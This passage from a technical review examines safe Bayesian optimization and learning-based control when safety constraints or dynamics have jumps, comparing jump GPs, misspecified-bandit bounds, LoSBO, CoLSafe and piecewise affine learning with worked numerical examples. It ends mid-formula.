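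Flowers and colleagues compared their modular version of the jump GP with the original on four data sets, repeatedly splitting the data at random into training and test sets. The modular version had the lower error in 96 of 100 repetitions on Phantom. It was the best of all tested methods in 76 of 100 repetitions on a star-shaped boundary, 27 of 30 on a function with four inputs, and 95 of 100 on a simulation of transport vehicles in a factory. On the factory data its lead was small, and an ordinary GP did about as well as the original jump GP.

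The paper reports only errors of the predicted mean, so these results don't test the intervals. In a one-dimensional illustration, the interval widens near the jumps, probably because the classifier's output is uncertain there and few measurements have a similar value of p. But the GP treats p as an exact coordinate, so if the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong class, the interval is narrow and lies around the wrong level.

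### Interval quality on functions with two regimes

*Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Polson and Sokolov, February 2026) tests a neural network that predicts quantiles. The network takes an input and a probability level, such as 0.05, and returns the value below which a measurement should fall with that probability. Two such values give an interval, and the user doesn't have to specify a kernel or a partition.

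One of their tests uses functions with two regimes, separated by a flat boundary through the centre of the input space. The regimes are draws from GPs with means of 0 and 13 and a standard deviation of 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. For each number of inputs, they generated 20 functions and trained both the network and an ordinary GP on 1,600 measurements per function. The table gives the root mean squared error and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a score for the whole predicted distribution where lower is better. Coverage is the share of test values inside the 90 per cent interval.

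| Inputs | Error, GP | Error, network | CRPS, GP | CRPS, network | Coverage, GP | Coverage, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.51 | 2.17 | 1.38 | 1.22 | not reported | 89.4% |
| 3 | 2.76 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.24 | not reported | 88.5% |
| 4 | 3.12 | 2.25 | 1.72 | 1.27 | not reported | 84.5% |

The errors probably include the noise in the test values, in which case no method can have an error below 2. After removing this noise, the GP's error is 1.5 with two inputs and 2.4 with four, and the network's is 0.8 and 1.0. The network is therefore much better than it appears from the raw errors.

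Its coverage of 89.4 per cent with two inputs, which looks almost perfect, is an average over the whole square. About 6 per cent of the square lies within 0.02 of the boundary, and this strip matters most for a safety constraint. The intervals could miss every test value in the strip, cover 95 per cent of the rest and still reach that average.

This test included neither version of the jump GP, but Polson and Sokolov compared the network with the modular jump GP on Phantom, the star and the factory data. On Phantom, the plain network's error was 0.095, nearly twice the modular jump GP's 0.053. When they followed Flowers and colleagues and added a classifier's output as an input, the network's error fell to 0.044. The result depended heavily on how well the classifier located the boundary. When its accuracy dropped from 99.98 to 82 per cent, the CRPS rose from 0.009 to 0.024. The network's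 90 per cent intervals contained 89 to 91 per cent of the test values on these data, but the paper gives no coverage for the modular jump GP.

Polson and Sokolov prove that a large enough network can approximate the true quantiles and that its average score approaches the best possible one as data accumulate. They state that these results do not guarantee correct coverage with finite data. Both proofs assume that the quantiles change continuously with the input, which excludes a true jump.

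Park's theorem concerns bias, and Flowers and colleagues prove nothing about their intervals. So none of the three works proves uniform coverage, or even pointwise coverage at a given parameter. The methods are designed to predict accurately, and their intervals are not safety certificates.

### The step example with a partition

Suppose runs at a = 0.3 and a = 0.5 returned 1 and a run at a = 0.7 returned −1. The ordinary GP from the penalty example predicts 1.30 at a = 0.4 and 0.56 at a = 0.55. Both true values are 1, and the prediction at 0.55 is almost five standard deviations too low. A partition model with a boundary anywhere between 0.55 and 0.7 uses only the two safe runs at these points and predicts 1 at both.

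Suppose the failed run was at a = 0.74 instead. The edge then lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.74. If the model puts it halfway, at 0.62, the unsafe parameter 0.61 falls on the safe side. The prediction there is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so with β = 2 the lower bound is 0.14 and the algorithm approves the parameter. With the ordinary GP, whose mean is distorted, the lower bound at the same point is −0.31, so the algorithm rejects the parameter. The ordinary GP's interval also misses the true value of −1, but in this case the algorithm still happens to make the cautious choice.

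A valid interval must account for uncertainty about the edge's position. If all positions between 0.5 and 0.74 are equally likely, a = 0.61 has only a 54 per cent chance of being safe, and a 95 per cent interval there must contain both 1 and −1. At an accepted risk of 2.5 per cent, the safe set ends at 0.506. The older Bayesian methods can produce such intervals by averaging their predictions over many sampled partitions. The jump GP omits this averaging to allow faster computation and more flexible boundaries.

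The situation is worse if the engineer has measured only the safe side. All values then equal 1, so the jump GP labels every neighbour 1 and reduces to an ordinary local GP. As shown earlier, such a GP fits too long a length scale to the flat data and approves parameters beyond 0.6. The modular version has the same problem because its clustering step finds only one level. Averaging over partitions helps only to the extent that the prior assigns probability to an edge in the unmeasured region, and the user has to supply that probability.

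Adjetey and She use a robust method that treats neighbours from across a jump as outliers. It gives each neighbour a correction, which is zero for most of them and absorbs the deviation of the rest. The user does not have to model the boundary, and Adjetey and She report good accuracy with hundreds of inputs. But a safe search produces many successful runs and few failures, so near a jump such a method could classify the only failed run as an outlier and predict a safe value.

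### Measuring near the boundary

More data near the edge would narrow down where it could be. Park, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Adaptive Design for Jump Regression Estimation*, study how to choose the next measurement when the function has jumps. They wanted to speed up electron microscopy by scanning only some of the pixels, and to map the chemical conditions under which carbon nanotubes grow.

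They begin with the error of an ordinary local fit, which weights nearby measurements by their distance. Next to a boundary, the fit's bias approaches the jump height multiplied by the share of the weight that falls on the other side. In the step example, a neighbourhood that extends 0.05 on each side of a = 0.59 has about 40 per cent of its width beyond the edge. With roughly equal weights, the estimate at that point is about 0.2 instead of 1. Denser measurements allow smaller neighbourhoods, which narrows the strip where this happens, but a point right beside the edge remains biased.

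Park and colleagues base their criterion for new measurements on such error properties. A criterion meant to reduce the bias from jumps has to place measurements at the boundary, because this bias occurs only there. Polson and Sokolov describe later work on jump GPs that also concluded that a method for choosing measurements has to account for the bias near boundaries.

A microscope can measure either side of a boundary with the same effort, whereas in controller tuning every measurement on one side is a failed run. SafeOpt also tends to measure at the border of its safe set, but only at parameters it has already certified, and in the step example those measurements give no information about the edge.

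The engineer can quantify the conflict if she knows that a = 0.1 is safe, that a = 1 is unsafe and that a single edge lies between them. Always testing the midpoint of the remaining range locates the edge to within 0.01 after seven experiments, three of which fail, at 0.775, 0.66 and 0.606. Moving up from 0.1 in steps of 0.01 takes 50 experiments, and only the last fails. If the machine cannot survive a single failure, the engineer cannot use either method.

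## Weaker smoothness assumptions, 2021 to 2026

When a failed run is unacceptable, an engineer has to rely on assumptions about the unknown function made before the first experiment. The classical bounds require a limit B on the function's RKHS norm, which hardly anyone can supply, and they exclude jumps. Since 2021, several groups have tried to weaken these assumptions. Some let the function deviate from the smooth class by a fixed amount, which admits jumps but makes the uncertainty tube very wide. Others replace the norm limit with a Lipschitz constant, which an engineer can at least relate to the machine, though it still excludes jumps.

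### A tolerance around the smooth class

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that some function g with RKHS norm at most B stays within a distance ε of the unknown function h:

|h(a) − g(a)| ≤ ε for all a.

The function h may have a much larger norm than g or lie outside the RKHS, so it may be discontinuous. The classical tube would contain g if the experimenter measured g, but she measures h, so each measurement contains an unknown error of up to ε in addition to the noise. Repeating an experiment does not average this error out, because it is the same every time.

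Bogunovic and Krause calculate how far these errors can shift the GP mean. With t measurements and a noise variance of s² in the GP formulas, the shift at a is at most (ε√t/s) σ(a). This gives a tube for g:

|g(a) − μ(a)| ≤ (β + ε√t/s) σ(a).

Since h can differ from g by another ε, the tube for h is

|h(a) − μ(a)| ≤ (β + ε√t/s) σ(a) + ε.

The factor in front of σ grows with the square root of the number of measurements, t. If s = 0.1 and σ stays at 0.1 at some parameter because all new experiments take place elsewhere, the allowed shift there is 2ε after four measurements and 10ε after a hundred. Data from other parts of the range therefore make the tube wider at that parameter. At a parameter that the experimenter tests repeatedly, σ shrinks roughly like s/√t and the allowed shift stays at about ε. If the kernel has its usual maximum of 1, with k(a, a) = 1, the allowed shift cannot be noticeably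 smaller than ε at any parameter a, because t experiments at a reduce σ(a) at least as much as any other t experiments. The tube for h therefore extends at least about 2ε to either side of the mean, however much data there are.

For a continuous function and a suitable kernel, ε can be arbitrarily small if B is large enough. If the function has a jump of size J, ε must be at least J/2, because no continuous function can approximate it more closely near the jump. In the step example, ε must be at least 1. For ε = 1, the function g = 0 satisfies the assumption with norm 0, and the assumption then means only that h lies between −1 and 1.

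After many safe runs at a = 0.5, the mean there is about 1 and the lower bound is at most about 1 − 2 = −1, so the tube cannot certify even this repeatedly tested parameter. Certification requires a mean more than 2ε above the threshold, which means a margin of at least J, as with Lipschitz steps on a grid. For the constraint that falls as 4 − 5a and then drops from 1 to −1, the straight line 3 − 5a stays within 1 of h everywhere. If the kernel's function space contains this line, ε = 1 is enough, and the tube can certify parameters up to about a = 0.4 at best. The Lipschitz search stopped at the same place, but here the limit does not depend on a grid.

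The tolerance does not help with steep continuous functions either. The ramp of width 0.01 has a norm of 20. Halving its values gives a function with norm 10 that stays within 0.5 of the ramp, so the user may enter B = 10 and ε = 0.5. The allowance of 2ε then equals the entire margin of 1.

Bogunovic and Krause did not design these bounds for safety. They want to keep the cumulative regret low, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward obtained, added up over all experiments. If ε is known, their first algorithm always tests the parameter with the highest upper bound for g. Its regret after T experiments is at most of the order

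B√(γT) + √((ln(1/δ) + γ) γT) + εT√γ,

where γ is the maximum information gain. For common smooth kernels, the first two terms grow more slowly than T, so their share per experiment vanishes. The last term leaves an average loss of about ε√γ per experiment, up to a constant.

Some loss proportional to εT is unavoidable. Bogunovic and Krause prove this with a reward that is zero everywhere except at a single point, where it is higher, and practically no search will find that point. Missing it loses some reward, but if the function were a constraint that fell below its threshold at that point, a controller that reached it could destroy the machine.

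Their second algorithm does not need to know ε. It works in episodes that double in length. In each episode, it tests the most uncertain parameters and then discards those that look inferior under the ordinary, unwidened tube. This tube may be wrong, and the algorithm may discard the best parameter, but a nearly optimal one always remains. In safe BO, however, a single parameter wrongly approved as safe can cause damage. Fiedler and colleagues point out that these schemes might test unsafe parameters and therefore do not help in that setting.

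### Cones instead of a norm limit

Fiedler and colleagues remove the GP from the safety argument. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), requires a valid Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise never exceeds. A measurement yₜ at aₜ then limits h at every other parameter:

yₜ − E − L|a − aₜ| ≤ h(a) ≤ yₜ + E + L|a − aₜ|.

These limits form a cone when plotted against a, opening to both sides of the measurement. The highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit form a tube that is certain to contain h at all parameters, whereas the GP bounds hold only with a chosen probability. LoSBO classifies a parameter as safe if the lower limit from at least one measurement reaches the safety threshold.

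SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant, but its cones start at the GP's lower bound, so a wrong kernel or a small β can make it unsafe. LoSBO uses the GP only to choose which of the approved parameters to test next, so the user can choose β freely and refit the length scale after every run. If the length scale fitted to safe measurements is far too long, the search may become inefficient, but the safe set stays the same.

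LoSBO loses the proof that the search gets close to the best reachable parameter. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some pathological cases, though they found none in their experiments. The noise bound also rules out normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit. Near the threshold, noise can make a safe parameter's measurement look unsafe and trigger an emergency stop. Setting E to twice the actual noise limit avoids such false alarms but makes the search more cautious.

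LoSBO fails at a jump in the same way as SafeOpt with a Lipschitz constant. In the step example, when a run returns 1, LoSBO certifies as safe every parameter within (1 − E)/L of the one tested, including unsafe parameters if the edge is closer than that.

Fiedler and colleagues mention a weaker condition that would also be sufficient:

h(a′) ≥ h(a) − φ(|a − a′|) for all a and a′,

where φ is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. This includes functions with infinitely steep slopes, such as the square root at zero, but still no jumps, because φ allows almost no change over a tiny distance.

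However, the safety proof uses only the inequality, not the continuity of φ, so it would also work with φ(d) = J + L·d for every positive distance d, which permits a drop of J anywhere. LoSBO could then approve new parameters around any point where the measured value exceeds the threshold by more than J + E. In the sloping constraint example, with J = 2, L = 5 and no noise, a run at a = 0.1 returns 3.5, which certifies everything up to 0.4. Later runs add nothing. In the flat step example, the margin is 1, so the algorithm approves nothing new. The engineer still has to know J in advance but no longer needs a grid to make the Lipschitz constant finite.

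### What the simulations tested

Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with several versions of SafeOpt on 100 smooth functions with an RKHS norm of 10. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 experiments per run. A run is unsafe if it includes at least one unsafe experiment. The last column compares the function's value at the algorithm's estimated best setting with the true optimum, both measured from the safety threshold.

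| Algorithm | Runs that did not start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
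| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Setting the norm limit to only twice the true value prevented two thirds of the SafeOpt runs from starting, so an engineer who is unsure of the norm cannot just choose a high limit.

The zero for LoSBO follows from its theorem, because the experiment satisfied both assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function, added ten per cent, and drew the noise from a bounded interval. The test shows that the cones are narrow enough to be useful on smooth functions, but it didn't cover a wrong L, which is the case that matters at a jump.

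In another test, the GP's length scale was four times too long, and SafeOpt had unsafe runs even with the correct norm bound. The reported rates are inconsistent, because the average over all functions (12.57 per cent) is higher than the rate for the worst function (9.43 per cent). LoSBO's safe set does not depend on the length scale.

### Two constraints on a test car

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* extends LoSBO to several constraints. The algorithm treats a parameter as safe only if, for every constraint, a cone from at least one earlier measurement certifies it. The team used it to tune up to three parameters of a steering controller, and each experiment was one lap of a test track. The first constraint limits the car's distance from the planned path to 2 m. The second requires the car's yaw rate, which is how fast it turns about its vertical axis, to stay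 below 0.2 rad/s after the team feeds the controller a false offset of 1 m on a straight. A higher rate indicates oscillation.

In the simulations, the team scaled each parameter to [0, 1] and set E to 0.1 for both constraints, with L at 10 for the path and 3 for the yaw rate. The margins cannot exceed 2 m for the path and 0.2 rad/s for the yaw rate, so one measurement certifies a distance of at most 0.19 under the path constraint and, apart from noise, 0.033 under the yaw-rate constraint. Steps this short only delay a failure at a jump.

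The team estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of points and expert knowledge. If a function has a jump, each halving of the grid spacing doubles the steepest slope between neighbouring points, whereas on a Lipschitz function that slope levels off. An engineer could use this to test for jumps in a simulator, where a failure does no harm, but the test would find only jumps that the simulator reproduces. For the real car, the team relied on expert knowledge and the simulation results, and reduced L for the yaw rate to 1.5, which doubles the permitted step.

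Neither the new algorithm nor the version of SafeOpt for several constraints violated a limit in the simulations, so the simulations provide no evidence that the cones were safer in practice. On the car, an Opel Astra, the team first tuned one parameter in 15 iterations and improved the objective by 70 per cent. They then tuned all three parameters in 13 iterations and improved it by about 28 per cent from the start of that second run. No safety violations occurred in the 28 laps. Even if the laps were independent, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10 per cent per lap, so the case for safety depends mainly on the assumptions.

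The guarantee assumes measurement errors of at most E, which did not hold throughout the experiment. The optimizer received some false measurements because of communication faults, and the team corrected them from the logs only afterward. A falsely high measurement can lead the method to certify an unsafe parameter, though the team describes the method as robust to these errors.

### CoLSafe: averaging nearby measurements

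Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*, replace the GP for a different reason. The computing time of a GP grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for small on-board computers. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, uses the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements:

μ(a) = Σₜ K(a, aₜ) yₜ / κ(a), where κ(a) = Σₜ K(a, aₜ).

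The weight K lies between 0 and 1 and is zero for measurements farther away than a chosen distance λ, the bandwidth. The simplest choice, the box kernel, weights all measurements within λ equally, and κ(a) is then the number of these measurements. Computing time grows in proportion to the total number of measurements, or more slowly with some preprocessing.

The extended version by Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, gives the following bound for a constraint with a single value and κ(a) > 1:

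|h(a) − μ(a)| ≤ Lλ + (2R/κ) √( κ ln( D√(1 + κ) / δ ) ).

D is the number of parameters on the search grid, and R limits the size of the noise. The first term covers the differences between h(a) and the values at nearby parameters, and each difference is at most Lλ. The second term covers the noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. If there is no measurement within λ of a, the bound is infinite.

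The 2023 formula does not contain D. Its proof considers one parameter and one number of measurements at a time, although the bound is stated for all of them at once. The 2025 version closes this gap, so its bound is uniform over the grid. It also adds a proof that the algorithm stops after finitely many experiments with a nearly optimal parameter from the safely reachable set.

The term Lλ in the error bound assumes continuity. In the step example with L = 2, λ = 0.1, R = 0.1, 100 parameters and δ = 0.05, ten runs at a = 0.55 might return 1 on average. The box kernel then gives an estimate of 1 at every parameter within 0.1 of 0.55, with an error bound of 0.2 + 0.19 = 0.39. At a = 0.62, the lower bound is 0.61, but the true value is −1. All ten measurements lie on the other side of the edge, so the bound would hold only if its first term were at least J = 2, which is too large for a measured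 value of 1 to certify any parameter.

With the box kernel, the estimate is discontinuous, so the rule that a continuous model misses a jump by at least J/2 does not apply. This is no advantage here, because the estimate jumps wherever a measurement enters or leaves the neighbourhood of a, and these places are unrelated to the edge of h.

Baumann and colleagues tested CoLSafe on a robot arm with seven joints that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In simulation, they tuned two parameters over about 400 runs. CoLSafe's safe set grew faster at first but stopped growing after about 60 runs, while SafeOpt's kept growing and ended up larger. The settings L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5 may partly explain why CoLSafe's set stopped growing, because they fix Lλ at 0.875 regardless of how much data is collected. Choosing the parameters for the last run took SafeOpt about an hour and CoLSafe 12.3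 seconds.

On the real arm, Baumann and colleagues tuned three stiffness factors between 0 and 1.2 times the manufacturer's values. CoLSafe started from the manufacturer's controller, improved the reward faster than SafeOpt and caused no failures. They caution that the comparison of exploration speed depends on the kernels and settings. They report no test with a discontinuous constraint. If the constraint measures the distance to the obstacle, an example they give in the 2023 paper, it probably changes gradually until contact.

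### Estimating the missing constant from data

LoSBO and CoLSafe still need the user to supply a constant L. Baumann and colleagues plan to estimate it from data in a future version of CoLSafe, but estimates from data can be too low. In the step example, noise-free runs below 0.6 all return 1, so the steepest observed slope is zero, and with L = 0 a single safe run is enough to certify the entire range.

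An estimate of the RKHS norm has the same weakness. The obvious estimate is √(yᵀK⁻¹y), the smallest norm of any function that passes through the measured values y. With the kernel 1 + min(a, a′), noise-free runs below 0.6, however many, give an estimate of exactly 1, the norm of the constant function 1, although the true step has no finite norm. With the squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.2, safe runs at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give 1.33, whereas three neighbouring grid values across the edge gave 566.

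These numbers are only lower limits on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and concluded that those based on finitely many points generally give only lower limits. The formulas also require exact function values, which noisy measurements do not provide.

A safety factor does not solve the problem. If the engineer multiplies the estimate of 1 by ten, so that B = 10, then under the kernel 1 + min(a, a′) a measurement of 1 certifies settings up to 0.01 away, and 0.604 is approved after a safe run at 0.595. A larger factor delays the failure, but on a smooth machine it may prevent exploration altogether, as the SafeOpt runs with twice the correct norm illustrate.

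Failed runs would improve the estimate. If one run succeeds at 0.59 and another fails at 0.7, the estimate rises from 1 to 6.1, and it keeps growing as the gap between the last success and the first failure narrows. For a function in the RKHS, the estimate would level off at or below the true norm. Continued growth therefore suggests a jump, but the engineer sees it only after running experiments on the unsafe side.

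No estimator can avoid this, because a constant function and the step produce the same data below 0.6. A proof that the estimate is valid must therefore rule out the step by assumption. It could assume that h is no rougher in the untested region than in the tested one, or that h is drawn at random from a population in which functions that produce such flat data rarely have a large norm. With the second assumption, the guarantee is marginal, as it is for tubes built from sampled functions, and its usefulness depends on whether the population's functions resemble the machine's.

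### Which assumptions are left

The table compares what the user has to know for each safety bound.

| Bound | RKHS norm limit | Lipschitz constant | Noise | Covers a jump of height J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SafeOpt | yes | yes | never exceeds a known limit (later versions allow unbounded noise) | no |
| Bogunovic and Krause | yes, for a nearby function | no | known size, may be unbounded | yes, if ε is at least J/2 |
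| LoSBO, one or several constraints | no | yes | never exceeds E | no |
| CoLSafe | no | yes | known size, may be unbounded | no |

LoSBO and CoLSafe remove the norm limit, and their safety no longer depends on whether a GP describes the machine correctly. The remaining constant, L, is easier for an engineer to check. Fiedler and colleagues suggest checking it against physics or a detailed simulation, for instance, but leave the user to judge each case. This is a substantial improvement for smooth machines. Assuming a finite L is still wrong for a machine with a jump, but an engineer who knows that a valve can hit its stop is more likely to notice the error.

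## Dynamics that switch between modes, 2017 to 2026

A single Lipschitz constant fails at a jump because it has to hold across the gap as well as on both sides of it. Many machines have only a few modes, each with smooth dynamics of its own: a foot is on the ground or in the air, a road is dry or icy. If an engineer models each mode separately, the constant only has to hold within a mode. The next state is then

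xₖ₊₁ = f_m(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ,

where m is the current mode and wₖ is noise. In some systems a rule selects the mode from the state and the command, as when a foot reaches the floor. In others the mode depends on a context outside the machine, such as the weight of an object in a gripper, which the sensors reveal only indirectly.

Control engineers call dynamics that switch between modes hybrid. In their October 2026 tutorial, Schoellig and colleagues still list hybrid dynamics as an extension that learning-based control has yet to make. In the easiest case, which Jackson, Frew and Laurenti (2021) study in *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems*, the controller selects the mode. The mode is therefore always known, and a GP for each mode, with a limit on the RKHS norm of that mode's dynamics, bounds the remaining error. A controller that has to infer the mode can also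 choose the wrong GP.

### A car on two surfaces

Aali and Liu (2024), in *Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Switching Systems*, simulate a 3,300 kg car on a road with two surfaces. The example shows how much a wrong mode matters. On surface 1, the full braking force slows the car, and rolling resistance at speed v adds 0.2 + 10v + 0.5v² newtons. On surface 2, only half the braking force takes effect, but rolling resistance is 1 + 50v + 4.5v² newtons. At 20 m/s the car slows down as follows.

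| Braking force | Deceleration on surface 1 | Deceleration on surface 2 | Jump height J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 N | 1.58 m/s² | 1.58 m/s² | 0 |
| 9,900 N | 3.12 m/s² | 2.35 m/s² | 0.77 m/s² |
| 19,800 N | 6.12 m/s² | 3.85 m/s² | 2.27 m/s² |

With the largest of these forces, the car stops after 33 m on surface 1 and after 58 m on surface 2.

Suppose the engineer has a learned model for each surface that is accurate to within 0.1 m/s² on that surface. If the controller uses the model for surface 1 on surface 2, the error can reach 2.37 m/s², which is J plus the 0.1 model error. More data on either surface would reduce the model error but not J.

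If the controller assigns 95 per cent probability to surface 1, averaging the two models gives a predicted deceleration of 6.01 m/s², which is wrong on both surfaces. A single interval that has to contain the deceleration with 99 per cent probability must cover both possibilities, so it extends from 3.75 to 6.22 m/s².

The first row of the table shows why cautious driving may not reveal the mode. At 20 m/s and 4,800 N, the lower grip and higher resistance of surface 2 cancel out, so the car behaves the same on both surfaces. A controller that had only braked this gently at this speed could not tell them apart, although their emergency stopping distances differ by 25 m.

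### Finding the modes and bounding the error within them

*Unsupervised Learning for Nonlinear PieceWise Smooth Hybrid Systems* (Lee, Marinho and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method for learning the modes from unlabelled recordings. The method groups the recorded states into a given number of clusters and fits a GP to the motion within each cluster. Further GPs learn the transitions, such as the reversal of a ball's velocity at the floor. Transitions are rare in the data, so the method creates more examples by interpolating between recorded ones. It then reassigns each state to the mode whose GPs best explain the next state, and repeats the process until the assignments stop changing. Finally, it trains classifiers to estimate the probability of each mode and transition.

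In a simulation of a bouncing ball, this model predicted two possible outcomes just before impact, one in which the ball kept falling and one in which it bounced. A single GP predicted only one outcome, as did an extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, even though the filter had the correct equations of motion. Two separate outcomes describe the uncertainty near a jump much better than one wide bell curve, but Lee and colleagues don't prove a bound on how often the true outcome matches neither prediction.

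Farsi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Piecewise Learning Framework for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, do prove an error bound for each region. They divide the state space into pieces and fit a simple model to each. For every state x and command u in a piece, the prediction error is at most

e + (L_x + L̂_x) r_x + (L_u + L̂_u) r_u.

Here e is the largest error at the sampled points, including the measurement error, and r_x and r_u are the radii of the largest gaps between samples in the state and the command. L_x and L_u are Lipschitz constants of the true system, and L̂_x and L̂_u are those of the model. A piece with dense samples has a tight bound even if the neighbouring piece has hardly any data.

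The designer divides a continuous system into these pieces with a grid, so the theorem does not cover jumps. But the proof only requires comparing points within the same piece, so it should also work for jumps if each piece lies within one mode. If the border between two modes runs through a piece, the dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant on that piece, and samples from only one side of the border would not reveal this.

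Farsi and colleagues used their bounds to verify a controller for a simulated pendulum. They could show that the pendulum returns to its upright position from a considerably larger region than three other methods allowed. The result depends on Lipschitz constants that the user supplies.

### Why an opponent can force errors at a boundary

Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake (2023), in *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems*, ask how well a learner can predict the output of a piecewise affine system when it does not know where the borders between regions are. In such a system, the output in each region is a linear function of the input plus a constant, and the borders are flat. At each step the learner receives an input, predicts the output and then sees the true output with noise. Its regret is the sum of the squared differences between its predictions and the noise-free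 outputs.

Block and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an opponent who chooses the system and the inputs can force an expected regret of at least T/2 over T steps, even with a single input and two regions.

In the step example, the opponent draws the edge at random before the first round and then always presents the midpoint of the interval in which the edge could still lie. The function is equally likely to be 1 or −1 there, whatever the learner has seen so far. If the learner predicts 0, the squared error is 1. If it predicts 1 or −1, the error is 0 or 4 with equal probability, which averages 2. Each answer halves the interval, so after 20 rounds the learner knows the edge to within a millionth of the original interval, but the next prediction is as hard as the first.

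This opponent has to place the inputs with unlimited precision, and random noise in the inputs prevents that. Block and colleagues express the condition as directional smoothness. A random input x is directionally smooth with constant q if, for every direction w of length 1, every number c and every distance r,

P( |w·x − c| ≤ r ) ≤ r/q.

The points where w·x = c form a flat border, so the condition limits the chance of landing close to any such border. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation s satisfies it with q ≈ 0.4s, in any number of dimensions. For s = 0.01, this value of q limits the chance of landing within 0.001 of a given border to at most 25 per cent, and direct calculation gives a tighter bound of 8 per cent.

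A simplified version of the step example shows how much randomness helps. Suppose the inputs are independent random draws and the outputs have no noise. After t draws, the next prediction can be doubtful only if the new input falls between the nearest earlier inputs on either side of the edge, which makes it the closest so far on its own side. At most two of the t + 1 draws are the closest on their side, and every draw is equally likely to be the latest, so the probability of a doubtful prediction is at most 2/(t + 1). Over 1,000 rounds this bound adds up to about 15 doubtful predictions on average, whereas the opponent could make all 1,000 doubtful.

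### The regret bound for piecewise affine systems

In a real control task the inputs are not independent, because each state depends on the previous ones and the controller changes as it learns. Block and colleagues require only that each input is directionally smooth given everything before it. For a dynamical system, they get this smoothness from noise in the motion and a little noise added to the commands.

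Their algorithm works in epochs. At the start of each epoch, an optimization routine fits the best piecewise affine model to all past data. The algorithm matches the new regions with those of the previous epoch, since the routine may number, merge or split them differently each time. It then adjusts the borders gradually with online gradient descent, which keeps the classifier from changing abruptly between epochs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

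C · T^(1−α) + ε T + K² (‖d₁‖ + … + ‖d_T‖),

where α is a fixed positive number, K is the number of modes, ε measures how far the routine falls short of the best fit, and dₜ is the part of the output at step t that the model cannot represent. If the last two terms are zero, the average error per step shrinks like T^(−α).

The factor C grows only polynomially with the input dimension, the number of modes, 1/q and the inverse of the gap between the modes' parameters. A simpler method that divides the input space into cells would need ten billion of them for ten dimensions with ten cells each. In exchange, the average error bound falls slowly with T, at a rate that Block and colleagues say may be far from optimal. If α were 0.1, the learner would need ten billion times as many steps to reduce the bound tenfold. The algorithm also relies on a routine for a fitting problem that has no efficient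 solution in the worst case, although common heuristics exist.

The proof treats the two errors from the driving example separately. Within a mode, the squared error of the estimated parameters is at most a constant times √T/n, where n is the number of steps on which the learner assigned that model to that true mode. The estimates therefore eventually become accurate for a mode that accounts for a tenth of all steps. For a patch of ice that the car has crossed once, n is too small for the theorem to apply.

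### Why a low average error is not a safety bound

A low average error does not rule out a run of large errors just after the car reaches a slippery surface, when the prediction matters most. Suppose the car's controller makes 20 predictions a second, and its average squared error over 10,000 predictions is 0.01 (m/s²)². When the car brakes with 19,800 N at 20 m/s, predicting with the wrong mode gives a squared error of 2.27² = 5.15 (m/s²)². The average is therefore compatible with 19 such errors, which could all occur in a row during the first second on the slippery surface.

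The regret bound therefore limits only the share of steps with a large error, and gives no interval for the step where the car brakes. Block and colleagues claim no such interval, and they point out that a learner typically cannot learn all regions with uniform accuracy because some are too hard to find.

They extend the result from single steps to trajectories of H steps, assuming that a single energy-like quantity never grows in any mode. The new bound limits the distance between the probability distributions of simulated and real trajectories, again summed over all episodes. This is useful for estimating an average reward, but a few trajectories can still go badly wrong even when the distance is small.

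The noise that makes low regret possible can be dangerous near a safety limit. If an engineer sets a = 0.59 in the step example and the machine adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 16 per cent of the runs go beyond 0.6. Directional smoothness keeps the inputs away from the border most of the time, whereas SafeOpt tends to choose experiments at the border of its safe set.

### Identifying an unobserved context

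An experimenter who can stop and test the system before each run does not have to guess its mode. In *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, Baumann and Schön (2024) apply this approach to a Furuta pendulum that may have a weight attached to its rod. The weight changes the dynamics and stays the same during a run. A camera photographs the weight, but a picture alone may not show how heavy it is.

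If the picture leaves too much doubt, the pendulum first runs with a controller that is safe for every weight, while an added test signal excites the system. The algorithm compares the recorded motion X with stored recordings X_c from each known context c, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average of k(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + average of k(X_cᵢ, X_cⱼ) − 2 · average of k(Xᵢ, X_cⱼ).

The kernel k measures how similar two recorded states are. If both recordings come from the same distribution, states are as similar across the recordings as within them, and MMD² approaches zero as the amount of data grows. The algorithm assigns the run to a stored context if MMD² is below a threshold.

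No finite sample can distinguish two distributions that are arbitrarily similar. Baumann and Schön therefore count two situations as different contexts only if their MMD² exceeds

η = 4 √(2/r) · (1 + √(2 ln(2/δ))),

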